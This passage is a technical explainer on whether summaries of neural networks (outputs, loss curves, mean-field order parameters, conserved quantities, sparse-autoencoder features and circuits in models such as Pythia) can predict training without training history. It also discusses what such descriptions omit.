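This result requires that no unit switch on or off for any of the three inputs during the run, and Wang and colleagues checked that none did in the 0.17 time units they simulated. A unit that switches moves to a group with a different pattern, bringing its own a, w and b, which the averages don't record. The equations also rely on ReLU having a constant slope on each side of zero. Similar equations work for other functions made of straight pieces, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that five averages suffice for GELU or SiLU, smooth functions that are common in large models.

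The 15 averages also determine the outputs only on the three training inputs. Determining the output for every possible input takes far more variables. As a function of x, the network's output is a line with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Each kink has a position and a change in slope, and small changes in the weights can alter all of these independently. If every w is positive, all the kinks are in different places, and every kink has a nonzero change in slope, then a smooth summary that reproduces the whole function exactly needs at least two variables per unit. That is two thirds of the number of weights, however wide the network is.

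### Very wide networks

There is a well-known limit in which the outputs do form a closed description. It appears if we replace the two weights with m pairs of weights and divide the sum of their products by the square root of m:

u = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ)/√m.

The learning operator K is the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ² over the pairs, and its rate of change is −4u(u − 2)/m. Setting m = 1 gives the original example. With m = 1,000 and a starting K of 2, K rises only to 2.003 while the output goes from 1 to 2. If the weights start as independent random numbers with an average square of 1, K is also close to 2 in almost every network. The output therefore follows u′ = −2(u − 2) very closely, and knowing its past or the weights would not noticeably improve the prediction.

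Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler (2018) showed that, in the limit of infinite width, a network's output becomes linear in its weights and the kernel keeps its initial value. The outputs then change during training as those of a linear regression do. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general version of this result.

In this limit, each weight hardly moves, because small changes to a great many weights add up to the change in the network's output. The patterns inside the network hardly change either, so the limit leaves out most of the internal development that researchers who study features want to explain.

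A network can be wide without being in this limit. If we divide the output by m instead of √m and speed up training by a factor of m, K changes at the rate −4u(u − 2) at every width. Wang and colleagues scaled their ReLU network this way. When they predicted its outputs with K frozen at its starting value, the error grew throughout the run, while the equations for the 15 averages stayed accurate.

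### Relabelling and rescaling

Many changes to a network's weights leave its outputs the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey these symmetries. Two are especially common:

- Relabelling swaps hidden units, along with all the weights attached to them.
- Rescaling multiplies the weights going into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divides the weights coming out of it by the same number.

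Relabelling the hidden units does not affect learning. The swapped units receive each other's gradients, so the two networks stay relabelled copies of each other and always have the same outputs. A description that ignores the order of the hidden units is therefore exactly closed, just as a count of opinions is closed when everyone is equally likely to meet. This also holds for momentum and Adam if we relabel the optimizer's variables. Although ignoring the order of 240 units merges a huge number of weight settings into one, it simplifies the description very little, because there are still 720 numbers to track.

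Rescaling affects learning. It turns the balanced network with weights (1, 1) into the unbalanced one with weights (2, 1/2), which has the same output but learns at a different speed.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives a general rule that distinguishes these cases. Suppose a matrix T changes the weights without changing the outputs. The gradient in the changed network is then the original gradient multiplied by the transpose of T⁻¹. The two networks keep matching after a gradient step if this equals T times the original gradient, which happens when T preserves all lengths and angles. Swapping or rotating coordinates preserves them, but rescaling doesn't. For example, rescaling (1, 1) to (2, 1/2) doubles a and halves the gradient with respect to a.

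Kim examined rescaling in trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attention head uses the product of its "query" and "key" weights to compute how much weight to give each part of the input. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every output unchanged, but halves the gradients of the query weights and doubles those of the key weights. Engineers sometimes use the size of gradients to choose which heads to remove from a model. Kim applied this method to two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions. It removed 22 heads from each, but four of the choices differed. Afterward, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. Since gradients also set the size of the next training step, rescaled copies will generally learn differently under plain gradient descent.

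In the eight public models that Kim checked, the paired weights were already somewhat unequal in size. Balancing them required factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so the imbalance was much smaller than in the example with weights 2 and 1/2.

Changing the training rule can also remove the effect. Zhao and colleagues describe Path-SGD, an algorithm that adjusts the step for each weight according to the other weights on the same path through the network. In the two-weight network, this amounts to dividing the rate of a by w² and the rate of w by a². The output then changes at the rate −2(u − 2), which depends only on u, so its equation is closed. Whether a description of the outputs needs the past therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on the network.

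### Conserved quantities

Rescaling (a, w) very slightly moves the weights in the direction (a, −w) without changing the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to that direction. Under gradient flow the weights move along the gradient, so aa′ − ww′ = 0, and a² − w² keeps its initial value throughout training. This value is 0 in the balanced network and 3.75 in the unbalanced one. The constant K² − 4u² is its square.

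Kunin and colleagues also derive similar conserved quantities from other symmetries. For a hidden ReLU unit, the sum of the squared outgoing weights minus the sum of the squared incoming weights is constant. The gradient on any batch of data is perpendicular to the rescaling direction, so random batches don't break the conservation by themselves.

Relabelling gives no conserved quantity in this way, because it can't be done in tiny steps. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) shows that such discrete symmetries still constrain the gradient at points they leave unchanged. For example, if two hidden units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical.

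Some continuous symmetries have no conserved quantity of their own either. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. The symmetry without a conserved quantity is a rotation, which preserves lengths and so doesn't affect how fast the outputs change during training.

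Conserved quantities let a fact about the initialization replace a measurement of the present weights. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, show this for the two-weight network. If c is the initial value of a² − w², then K = √(c² + 4u²), so

u′ = −√(c² + 4u²) (u − 2).

Someone who knows the initial weights can predict the network's future output from its present output, and nothing else in the training record would improve the prediction. This also holds for any other target or loss.

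For ReLU networks of any depth with no zero weights, Marcotte and colleagues prove that the present weights can be recovered, at least locally, from the initial values of the conserved quantities and the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. In the ReLU network with 240 hidden units, the whole function fixes two numbers per unit, the position and size of its kink, and the initialization fixes a third, a² − w² − b². Together these determine the unit's three weights. So two thirds as many variables as weights can be enough for a closed description of the function, provided the initial value of a² − w² − b² is known for each unit.

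Even when the initial weights are known, a network's outputs don't always determine how it will respond to further training. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, studies two-layer linear networks with more hidden units than inputs or outputs. The reduced description is the matrix that maps inputs to outputs, which determines the entire function the network computes. If the network has one input and one output, the initial weights and this matrix together determine the learning operator, whatever the training loss. In all other cases, they almost surely don't when the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Two different losses can then take the same initial network to the same function with different learning operators. So two networks that compute the same function can learn differently afterward because they were trained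 on different data. Tao's result concerns exact prediction under gradient flow and doesn't estimate the size of the difference, so the matrix might still be a good approximate description.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, prove that a layer with GELU or SiLU has no quantity that stays constant during training whatever the data, apart from trivial constants. SwiGLU, a type of layer in many current language models, multiplies two signals together, and as a result it conserves the difference between the squared sizes of two sets of weights. Attention heads have conserved quantities too. The lack of conserved quantities in GELU layers means only that no fixed number from the initialization can stand in for a hidden variable on every dataset. It doesn't make the layers' outputs closed.

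### How the conserved quantities drift

Real training takes finite steps, and in the two-weight network, a gradient step of size α multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − α²(u − 2)². With α = 0.1, the first step reduces a² − w² in the unbalanced network from 3.75 to 3.71. Halving the step size cuts the change per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total drift falls by about half. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) reports that in experiments on larger networks, the total drift grew as the step size raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.6.

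The drift doesn't make u and K any less useful as a description. Writing e for the error u − 2, a gradient step gives

u(next) = u − αeK + α²e²u

K(next) = K − 4αeu + α²e²K.

These equations are exact and still contain no other variables, but we can no longer calculate K exactly from the initial weights and the present output.

Weight decay has a larger effect over time. This common technique pulls every weight towards zero at a rate λ times its size, which makes a² − w² shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt). Kunin and colleagues combine weight decay with the leading effect of finite steps. If D is the difference between the squared sizes of two sets of weights related by rescaling, and G₁ and G₂ are the squared sizes of their gradients, then

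D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0) + α ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−s)) (G₁(s) − G₂(s)) ds.

The contribution of the initialization fades during training, and the contribution of each past gradient fades at the same rate, much as in a memory kernel. Kunin and colleagues compared the formula with the training of VGG-16, an image classifier, and found an almost perfect match. The fading can be slow. With the step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 used in one of their runs, the initialization's contribution takes about 35,000 steps to halve.

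After long enough training with weight decay, predicting the outputs may no longer require this part of the past. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) reports that for several types of layer, the quantities that gradient flow conserves are zero at the optimum when there is weight decay. When the conserved quantity is zero in the two-weight network, K equals 2u and the equation for the output is closed.

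Adam changes the conserved quantities much faster than plain gradient descent does. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), an Adam step changes them in proportion to the step size, while a plain gradient step changes them in proportion to the square of the step size. A simplified version of Adam moves every weight up or down by the same amount. With a step size of 0.01, it raises the unbalanced network's a² − w² from 3.75 to 3.78, about 80 times the change from a plain gradient step.

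Simplified Adam conserves a different quantity, a − w, in the two-weight network. Both weights rise by the same amount at each step, so a − w stays at 1.5 while the output approaches its target. But *Transformative or Conservative?* found no conserved quantities for this optimizer in numerical checks of larger two-layer linear networks.

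## Large networks: fresh data, reused data and memory

People who train networks usually watch the loss, a single number with even less information about the network than its list of outputs. Suppose a model's error has two components, and the loss is the sum of their squares. During training, the first square decays as e^(−2t) and the second as e^(−0.2t). Linear regression behaves like this when one input has ten times the variance of another, because gradient descent corrects errors faster in directions where the inputs vary more.

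Two runs both have a loss of 1 now, but the loss splits differently between the fast and slow components:

| Fast and slow parts now | Loss one time unit ago | Loss now | Loss one time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.31 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.82 |

So the loss alone is not closed, but its past curve tells the runs apart. A steep recent fall means that the fast component still had a lot of error in it. Two readings are enough for an exact prediction:

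L(next) = 0.954 L(now) − 0.111 L(before).

More weights don't necessarily make this harder. If the error has 1,000 components, and half decay at one rate and half at another, the two group totals still predict the loss exactly. Physicists use the term "order parameters" for totals or averages that summarize a large system. But if all 1,000 components decayed at different rates, an exact rule for the loss would need 1,000 readings.

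### Order parameters with fresh data

To study large networks, physicists often use an invented task in which a fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" network learns from the labels. In the simplest case both are linear. The input x has N independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's output is the sum of wᵢxᵢ divided by √N, and the teacher's output has the same form with weights wᵢ*. Let D be the average of (wᵢ − wᵢ*)² over the weights. The student's expected squared error on a new example equals D.

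Suppose every training step uses a new example. If the student's error on it is e, a step of size α changes wᵢ by −αexᵢ/√N. Working out the squares shows that D changes by

(−2α + α²) e²/N,

because the average of xᵢ² is very close to 1 when N is large. The example is new, so the average of e² is D. Over many steps the random differences between examples cancel out, and if one unit of time is N steps,

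D′ = −(2α − α²)D.

This equation is closed, so knowing the individual weights or the past values of D would not improve its predictions. With a step size of 0.5, D falls to 47% of its value in N steps, whether N is a thousand or a million.

Networks with hidden units need more order parameters. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, use the overlaps between weight vectors, where the overlap of two vectors is the average product of their entries. If the student and teacher have two hidden units each, there are three overlaps within the student and four between student and teacher. These seven numbers and the student's two output weights form a closed description in the limit of large N. They are enough because each hidden unit adds up many small random terms, so the sums follow a bell curve, and the overlaps fix how the sums for different units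 vary together. Because this description is small, Mignacco and Mori can use standard control theory to find the best schedule for the step size or the order of tasks. Finding it is often infeasible when the description includes all the weights.

*High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) traces this line of work to 1995, when David Saad, Sara Solla and other physicists derived such equations for networks trained on fresh data. Proofs followed in 2019 and 2020. In 2022 Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath extended the theory to a broader class of models, whose order parameters they called summary statistics. They also covered critical points, where the average forces vanish and random fluctuations can determine what happens next.

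### When an example comes back

The calculation of D′ assumed that the example was new. Suppose instead that the trainer keeps drawing from a fixed dataset. A step on an example with error e changes the student's output on that same example by −αe. With a step size of 0.5, one step reduces an error of 2 to 1. The same step changes D by only about one part in N, so someone who tracks D alone can't see that the student now does unusually well on this example.

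When the example comes back, its error depends on how large the error was last time, and therefore on the weights the student had then. It also depends on how far the steps on other examples have undone the correction. For a student with one hidden unit, squared loss and one example per step, Fan and Wang's equation for the unit's input z on a training example has this form:

z(t) = G(t) − α Σ S(t,s) e(s).

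The sum runs over the earlier times s at which the example came up. G(t) is a random value like the one an unused example would give. e(s) is the slope of the loss with respect to z at time s (in a linear model, the error), and S(t,s) is the fraction of the correction made at time s that remains at time t. If the trainer draws each example at random, the number of terms in the sum is random too. After as many steps as there are examples, about 37% of them have not come up and about 26% have come up more than once.

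If no example is used twice, the sum is empty whenever the student trains on an example, and the memory disappears. A very large dataset has almost the same effect, because a short run rarely draws the same example again.

### Following one weight

Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses, turns this reasoning into equations for a whole network. It replaces the network's many interacting weights with one representative weight. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) derives the theory for linear regression by adding an input, with its own weight, to a model that already has a great many.

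The existing model's error on each training example, multiplied by the new input's value on that example, pushes on the new weight. The new input's values are random and did not affect these errors, so the pushes add up to a random force that follows a bell curve. Since the errors change gradually, the force at one moment is correlated with the force a little later.

The new weight also slightly changes the model's output on every example. The other weights then move a little differently, which changes the later errors, and those errors affect how the new weight moves. Each of these effects is tiny, but they add up, so the new weight's past affects its later movement through the rest of the model.

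Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, give an equation for the representative weight w that covers nonlinear models too. In slightly different notation, it is

w′(t) = −g(w(t)) − Γ(t)w(t) − ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) w(s) ds + F(t).

- g(w) is the pull of any penalty on the weights, such as weight decay.
- Γ(t)w(t) is the immediate effect of the weight on its own gradient.
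- R(t,s) is a response function. It measures how much a small change in the model's output on an example at time s changes the slope of the loss on that example at a later time t. The integral adds up the effects of all the weight's earlier values.
- F(t) is the random force, or noise. Its correlation between two times is proportional to the average product of the loss slopes at those times.

When a teacher provides the labels, there is also a pull that depends on the teacher's weight. As in the Mori–Zwanzig equation, the right-hand side has a present part, a memory part and a noise part.

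R, Γ and the correlations of F are averages over weights or examples that follow these same equations, so the averages and the equations have to be solved together. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a numerical method for a similar theory of neurons. The method simulates many copies of the representative neuron, recalculates the averages from them, and repeats.

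Nishiyama and Imaizumi call their equations a "closed system", meaning that they contain no further unknowns. The equations still depend on past values of the order parameters, because the unknowns include functions of two times, such as the correlation between a weight's value now and its value at every earlier moment. Huang and Deng accordingly describe the single-neuron process as non-Markovian.

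### What fresh data changes

With fresh data, the response function R is zero and the noise has no correlation between different times. The equation for the representative weight becomes

w′(t) = −g(w(t)) − Γ(t)w(t) + uncorrelated noise,

plus the teacher's pull if there is one. Everything on the right now depends on the present. Fan and Wang obtain this by letting the dataset grow much faster than the number of inputs N, while the number of training steps stays proportional to N.

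An equation without memory may still need more than a few order parameters. The rate of change of the average w² involves the average of w·g(w). Under ordinary weight decay, g(w) is proportional to w, so this is a multiple of the average w² and the overlaps are closed. If g(w) is instead tanh(w), a pull that levels off for large weights, the average w² no longer determines the average of w·g(w). For example, if every weight is 1 or −1, the average w² is 1 and the average of w·g(w) is 0.76. If 1% of the weights are 10 or −10 and the rest are zero, the average w² is still 1, but the average of w·g(w) is 0.10. Fan and Wang point out that the overlaps are no longer closed for such penalties. Predicting them then requires the whole distribution of weight values, but not its past.

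### What reused data changes

In linear regression with reused data, the memory appears directly in an equation for the training loss. Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive

L(t) = L₀(t) + (α/B) ∫₀ᵗ H(t−s) L(s) ds,

where B is the batch size and one unit of time is N/α steps. L₀ is the loss that training on the whole dataset at every step would give. The integral adds the effect of choosing batches at random. At each earlier time s, this choice disturbed the weights by an amount that depended on the loss at that time, and H(t−s) describes how the disturbance affects the loss later. Courtney Paquette and colleagues had already found equivalent equations by another method.

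The kernel H(t) is the average of λ²e^(−2λt) over the rates λ at which the student learns in different directions. The rates differ because, although all the inputs have the same variance, chance makes some combinations of them vary more than others in a finite dataset. With twice as many examples as weights, the rates range from 0.086 to 2.91. The loss therefore mixes fast and slow components, as in the two-component example, but with a continuous range of rates instead of two.

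As the dataset grows, all the rates approach 1 and H(t) becomes e^(−2t). Differentiating the equation then removes the integral. If the labels have no errors and the batch size is 1, the result is L′ = −(2 − α)L, which is the earlier equation for D in different units of time.

Although these equations have memory, an observer doesn't always need to watch the run to predict its loss. In the limit of large N, all runs with the same settings and initial statistics follow the same loss curve. An observer who knows the settings and initial statistics can calculate this curve in advance and read off the next value from the elapsed time alone. Past losses help an observer who doesn't know how the run began, or who wants one rule that covers runs with different beginnings.

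Reuse can also help a student learn. Suppose the teacher computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, with variance 1, and gives the label y = z³ − 3z. The averages of yz and y(z² − 1) are both zero, so early steps on fresh examples give the student very little information about the direction of the teacher's weights. When an example is reused, the student's output on it already depends on its label, and in a nonlinear student the new gradient can involve higher powers of y. The average of y³z is 324, so these powers carry information about the direction. Earlier work found that reusing data can make such tasks learnable with a number of examples proportional to N. Fan and Wang recover a version of this result by comparing their equations for fresh and reused data.

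### How long the memory lasts

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate how long a small push to the weights persists in linear regression with a fixed dataset. If there are more examples than weights, the effect of the push eventually decays exponentially. With half as many examples as weights, on average half of the effect remains forever, because the examples constrain only half of the directions in which the weights can move, and training never changes the weights in the other directions.

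Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, show how this lasting effect changes the error on new examples. Suppose the teacher's weights have an average square of 1, the labels contain no errors, and there are twice as many weights as examples. Their derived formula then gives a squared error on new examples of 0.5 for a student that starts with all its weights at zero, and 1 for a student that starts with random weights whose average square is 1. Both students fit the training data perfectly.

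The starting weights matter here because part of them remains in the final weights. Weight decay would gradually remove that part.

### What has been proved

Fan and Wang's theorem covers stochastic gradient descent itself, with batches that are a vanishing fraction of the dataset. The number of examples and the input dimension grow in fixed proportion, while the number of hidden units and the number of passes through the data stay fixed. The theorem assumes inputs with independent entries of equal variance, a smooth loss and penalty, and randomly drawn batches. Going through the data in a fixed order would give different, usually more complicated equations.

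Previous results on reused data were narrower. Francesca Mignacco and colleagues developed a theory in 2020 for batches that contain a fixed fraction of the dataset, and Cédric Gerbelot and colleagues published a proof in 2024. Paquette and colleagues treated small batches, but only for linear regression.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi's theorem is about an approximation to stochastic gradient descent that replaces the random choice of batches with continuous Gaussian noise. For linear regression, or without the noise, the theorem holds for training runs of any fixed length. For other models, they prove it only up to a time that gets shorter as the noise increases, though they expect it to hold beyond that. Fan and Wang show that, outside linear regression, this approximation and stochastic gradient descent itself have different limits.

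The difference can be small in practice. Nishiyama and Imaizumi trained a classifier with 1,024 inputs on 2,048 examples, in batches of 10. Their equations predicted its training and test errors well at several noise levels, even though the classifier wasn't smooth enough for their theorem to apply.

### Memory that remains with fresh data

Training on a stream of new examples removes only the memory that comes from the data. Bordelon and Pehlevan analyse a model that passes its inputs through a frozen random matrix and trains only the weights after it. Each step uses a new batch, so the response function for the data vanishes. But the model reuses the matrix at every step, and the matrix has its own response function and produces noise that stays correlated over time. These effects shrink as the number of rows in the matrix grows.

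Training the matrix doesn't remove the memory either. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) studies deep linear networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Switching from a fixed dataset to fresh batches removes the data's memory term from the equations, but sums over all earlier training steps remain.

These sums come from the weight matrices. At any step, a matrix equals its random starting value plus all the updates so far, and each update is a product of the signals that were passing forwards and backwards through the network at the time. A theory that follows a representative neuron instead of the whole matrix has to keep a record of those signals. The record isn't needed when the current matrix is known, because the matrix contains the sum of the updates.

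So fresh data alone doesn't guarantee a closed description. Mignacco and Mori's overlaps give one because their student has only a few hidden units, however many inputs it has. In Lauditi and colleagues' networks, both the input and the hidden layers are large, and a few current overlaps can't replace the matrices between the hidden layers.

### How far these models are from language models

Unlike these models, large language models have wide, nonlinear layers, and their inputs are words that depend strongly on one another. Theories of deep nonlinear networks exist, but they need other simplifications. One limit that Lauditi and colleagues use takes the width to infinity while holding the batch size and number of steps fixed. They say it overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model. Huang and Deng regard the effects of finite width and finite data as the main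 open problem for the theory.

The infinite-width theory works well for some image classifiers. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. The theory predicts that most of them keep the distribution they had at random initialization, and that training moves only a few out of that range. Lauditi and colleagues saw this pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their networks of width 256 behaved much like those of width 2,048.

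They found a different pattern in GPT-style language models and in classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has many more classes. In these models, training reshaped the whole distribution of singular values instead of separating a few from the rest. They reproduced this in a linear network with very many outputs, which suggests that the number of outputs is part of the reason. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so a summary that tracks only a few directions in each weight matrix would probably miss much of what training changes.

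## What feature and circuit descriptions leave out

A list of features tells us far more about a network than its loss does, and a circuit diagram also shows how the parts interact. Both are still coarse-grainings of the weights, and researchers have measured some of the information they omit. Whether the omitted information is related to training history depends on which process someone wants to predict.

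### Layers, tokens and training steps

When a transformer processes a text, each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before. Given the weights, the activations at one layer, across all positions in the text, determine everything the later layers compute. If researchers describe those activations with a list of features, the part the features miss, called the "error term", still passes into the next layer and affects later features.

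A language model also generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probabilities for the next token depend on the weights and all the text so far. Predicting them may require the features active on earlier tokens as well as those on the latest one, because attention heads retrieve information from earlier tokens.

Both processes can run in a model after its training has finished. The past information that helps comes from an earlier layer or an earlier part of the text, and anyone running the model has access to both. Training history matters only when someone wants to predict how the features or circuits will change as the weights change during training.

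### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

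A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. If a stands for the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

a ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

where b is constant, each v is a fixed direction of length 1, and each f is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is on the current input. The directions make up the dictionary. There are usually many more of them than there are activations, but only a few should be active at once. In the basic version, training therefore minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and try to work out what it represents.

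The sparsity penalty causes some of the error. Suppose a feature has true strength x and doesn't overlap with any others. The autoencoder records a strength f that minimizes (x − f)² + λf, where λf is the penalty. This gives f = x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, it records a strength of 1 as 0.8 and a strength of 0.15 as zero. Newer designs reduce this effect, but every dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained.

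Researchers test how much the error matters by putting the reconstructed activations back into the network. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. A circuit made of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which could make this worse. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed, but warned that converting a loss into an equivalent amount of computing power is hard.

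A large reconstruction error doesn't always have a large effect, though. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the activations of seven language models into components, using four older methods instead of sparse autoencoders. They then kept only some of the components, choosing them in one case to reproduce the activations and in another to preserve the model's predictions. These are the medians:

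| Components chosen to preserve | Share kept | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.9% | 0.37 points |
| Predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 2.0% | 0.80 points |

A reconstruction error of 1 is what one would get by replacing every activation with its average. So the second choice reproduced the activations hardly better than that, but the predictions barely changed. (The "change in predictions" is a measure called KL divergence, as a percentage of the model's original loss.)

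Bernas and colleagues explain that, for small errors, the change in predictions is roughly half the squared error times the network's sensitivity in the direction of the error. With made-up numbers, a squared error of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.02 change the predictions by 0.009, while a squared error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1 change them by 0.05. They tested only one predicted token per text, so their results don't show whether small changes would build up over a long answer.

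Autoencoders with different random starts can also learn different dictionaries of features, according to a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that Biderman and colleagues cite. A coarse-graining is supposed to assign one value to each full state, but here the same weights can get two different feature lists. If a feature is missing from the list at the next checkpoint, training may have removed it, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the same activations differently.

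Using one dictionary for every checkpoint avoids this problem, but its error may grow as the network moves away from the checkpoint used to fit the dictionary. Biderman and colleagues also point out that autoencoders find plausible features in randomly initialized networks, so an interpretable feature is weak evidence that the network learned anything.

### What a circuit leaves out

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". One of the models was Pythia-1b, which has about a billion weights and public checkpoints from its training. The circuit they found in the fully trained model has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act on the subject and pass on whether it is plural, the head carries this information to the end of the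 phrase, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

They measured the model's preference for the right verb by the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. The average was 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1. They then ran two tests:

- **Necessity.** They replaced the circuit's activations with their averages. The preference fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1, so the circuit accounts for (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% of it.
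- **Sufficiency.** They ran the model on one sentence but gave the circuit its activations from the sentence with the opposite subject ("key" for "keys"). A complete switch would have changed the preference from 3.48 to −3.48. It changed to −2.29, which is 83% of the way.

Yao and colleagues regard the circuit as only part of the mechanism. A second attention head and neurons that act on the preposition also carry some of the information. The researchers also left out the first-layer neurons, because disabling them damages the model in general.

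These percentages are averages over 192 pairs of sentences. A necessity of 78% could mean that the circuit accounts for 78% of the preference in every sentence, or that it accounts for all of the preference in most sentences and none in the rest, where the model uses a different mechanism. Researchers can avoid averaging by tracing the computation for a single prompt in an attribution graph. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, a research digest, such graphs explain only a minority of prompts.

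Backup components are easy to miss because they do little until another component fails. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right answer, but the second acts only when the first is inactive. Disabling either head alone changes nothing, so each appears unnecessary, but disabling both destroys the behaviour. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this kind in GPT-2, in the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

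A circuit diagram can also contain connections that do nothing useful. A transformer's components communicate by adding to and reading from a shared list of numbers. Multiplying the matrices that write to this list by those that read from it gives the direct effect of one component on another, called a virtual weight. If there are more components than numbers in the list, the directions they use have to overlap, which creates virtual weights between components whether or not a connection would be useful. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart, and at that spacing each has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two.

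Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer model in which 4,096 tokens share a list of 256 numbers. On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still works because other paths outweigh this connection. A circuit drawn from the largest weights would include it and might omit the connection to "E", which the model needs to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE.

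The original model has 2.9 million weights, but writing out all its virtual weights gives about 331 million. Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by how much they affect the model's outputs. Removing the weakest 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million virtual weights, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model. They measured these effects on the training data, so a connection that other paths always outweigh there could still matter on unusual text.

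A complete account of a large model would be harder still, and Turner and colleagues note that their measures don't scale well to the largest models. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because people need interpretability to investigate and catch misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

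### Gaps in the description of a frozen network

When Yao and colleagues added an adverb to their test sentences, the 18-neuron circuit failed to account for the model's choice of verb, so the circuit diagram alone isn't enough to predict what the model will do with such sentences. This gap isn't memory, because the weights are fixed and there is no next value of the circuit to predict.

For a frozen network, the question is instead whether the description determines the output for every input. To fix the adverb problem, one can run the model on more sentences or add the missing components to the diagram. Examining an earlier checkpoint with a different circuit would be much less useful.

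Such gaps are hard to notice from the data used to produce the description. Biderman and colleagues discuss a study of BERT, an older language model, in which neurons and directions appeared to represent simple concepts, partly because the datasets were narrow. They recommend testing an interpretation on inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but remove other ways of getting the right answer.

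### From one checkpoint to the next

Pythia-1b learned agreement early. It got both sentences right in 99.0% of the test pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and in 94.8% at the end of training. Yet Yao and colleagues found that the circuit kept changing. At first, two attention heads in one of the last layers carried nearly all the information about the subject. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. Neurons that had worked with one of the old heads gradually switched to the new one.

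Yao and colleagues also followed ten runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. None of the 11 runs had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 as at the end. The main heads early in training were therefore a poor guide to the final ones, even though the models already showed the behaviour.

The neurons were more predictable. In Pythia-1b, it took at least about 42 of the top-ranked neurons on the subject to account for half the effect at step 8,000, and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the final set. In most runs, the circuit needed fewer neurons as training went on, but in two of the smaller models the number rose sharply late in training, at the same time as spikes in the loss.

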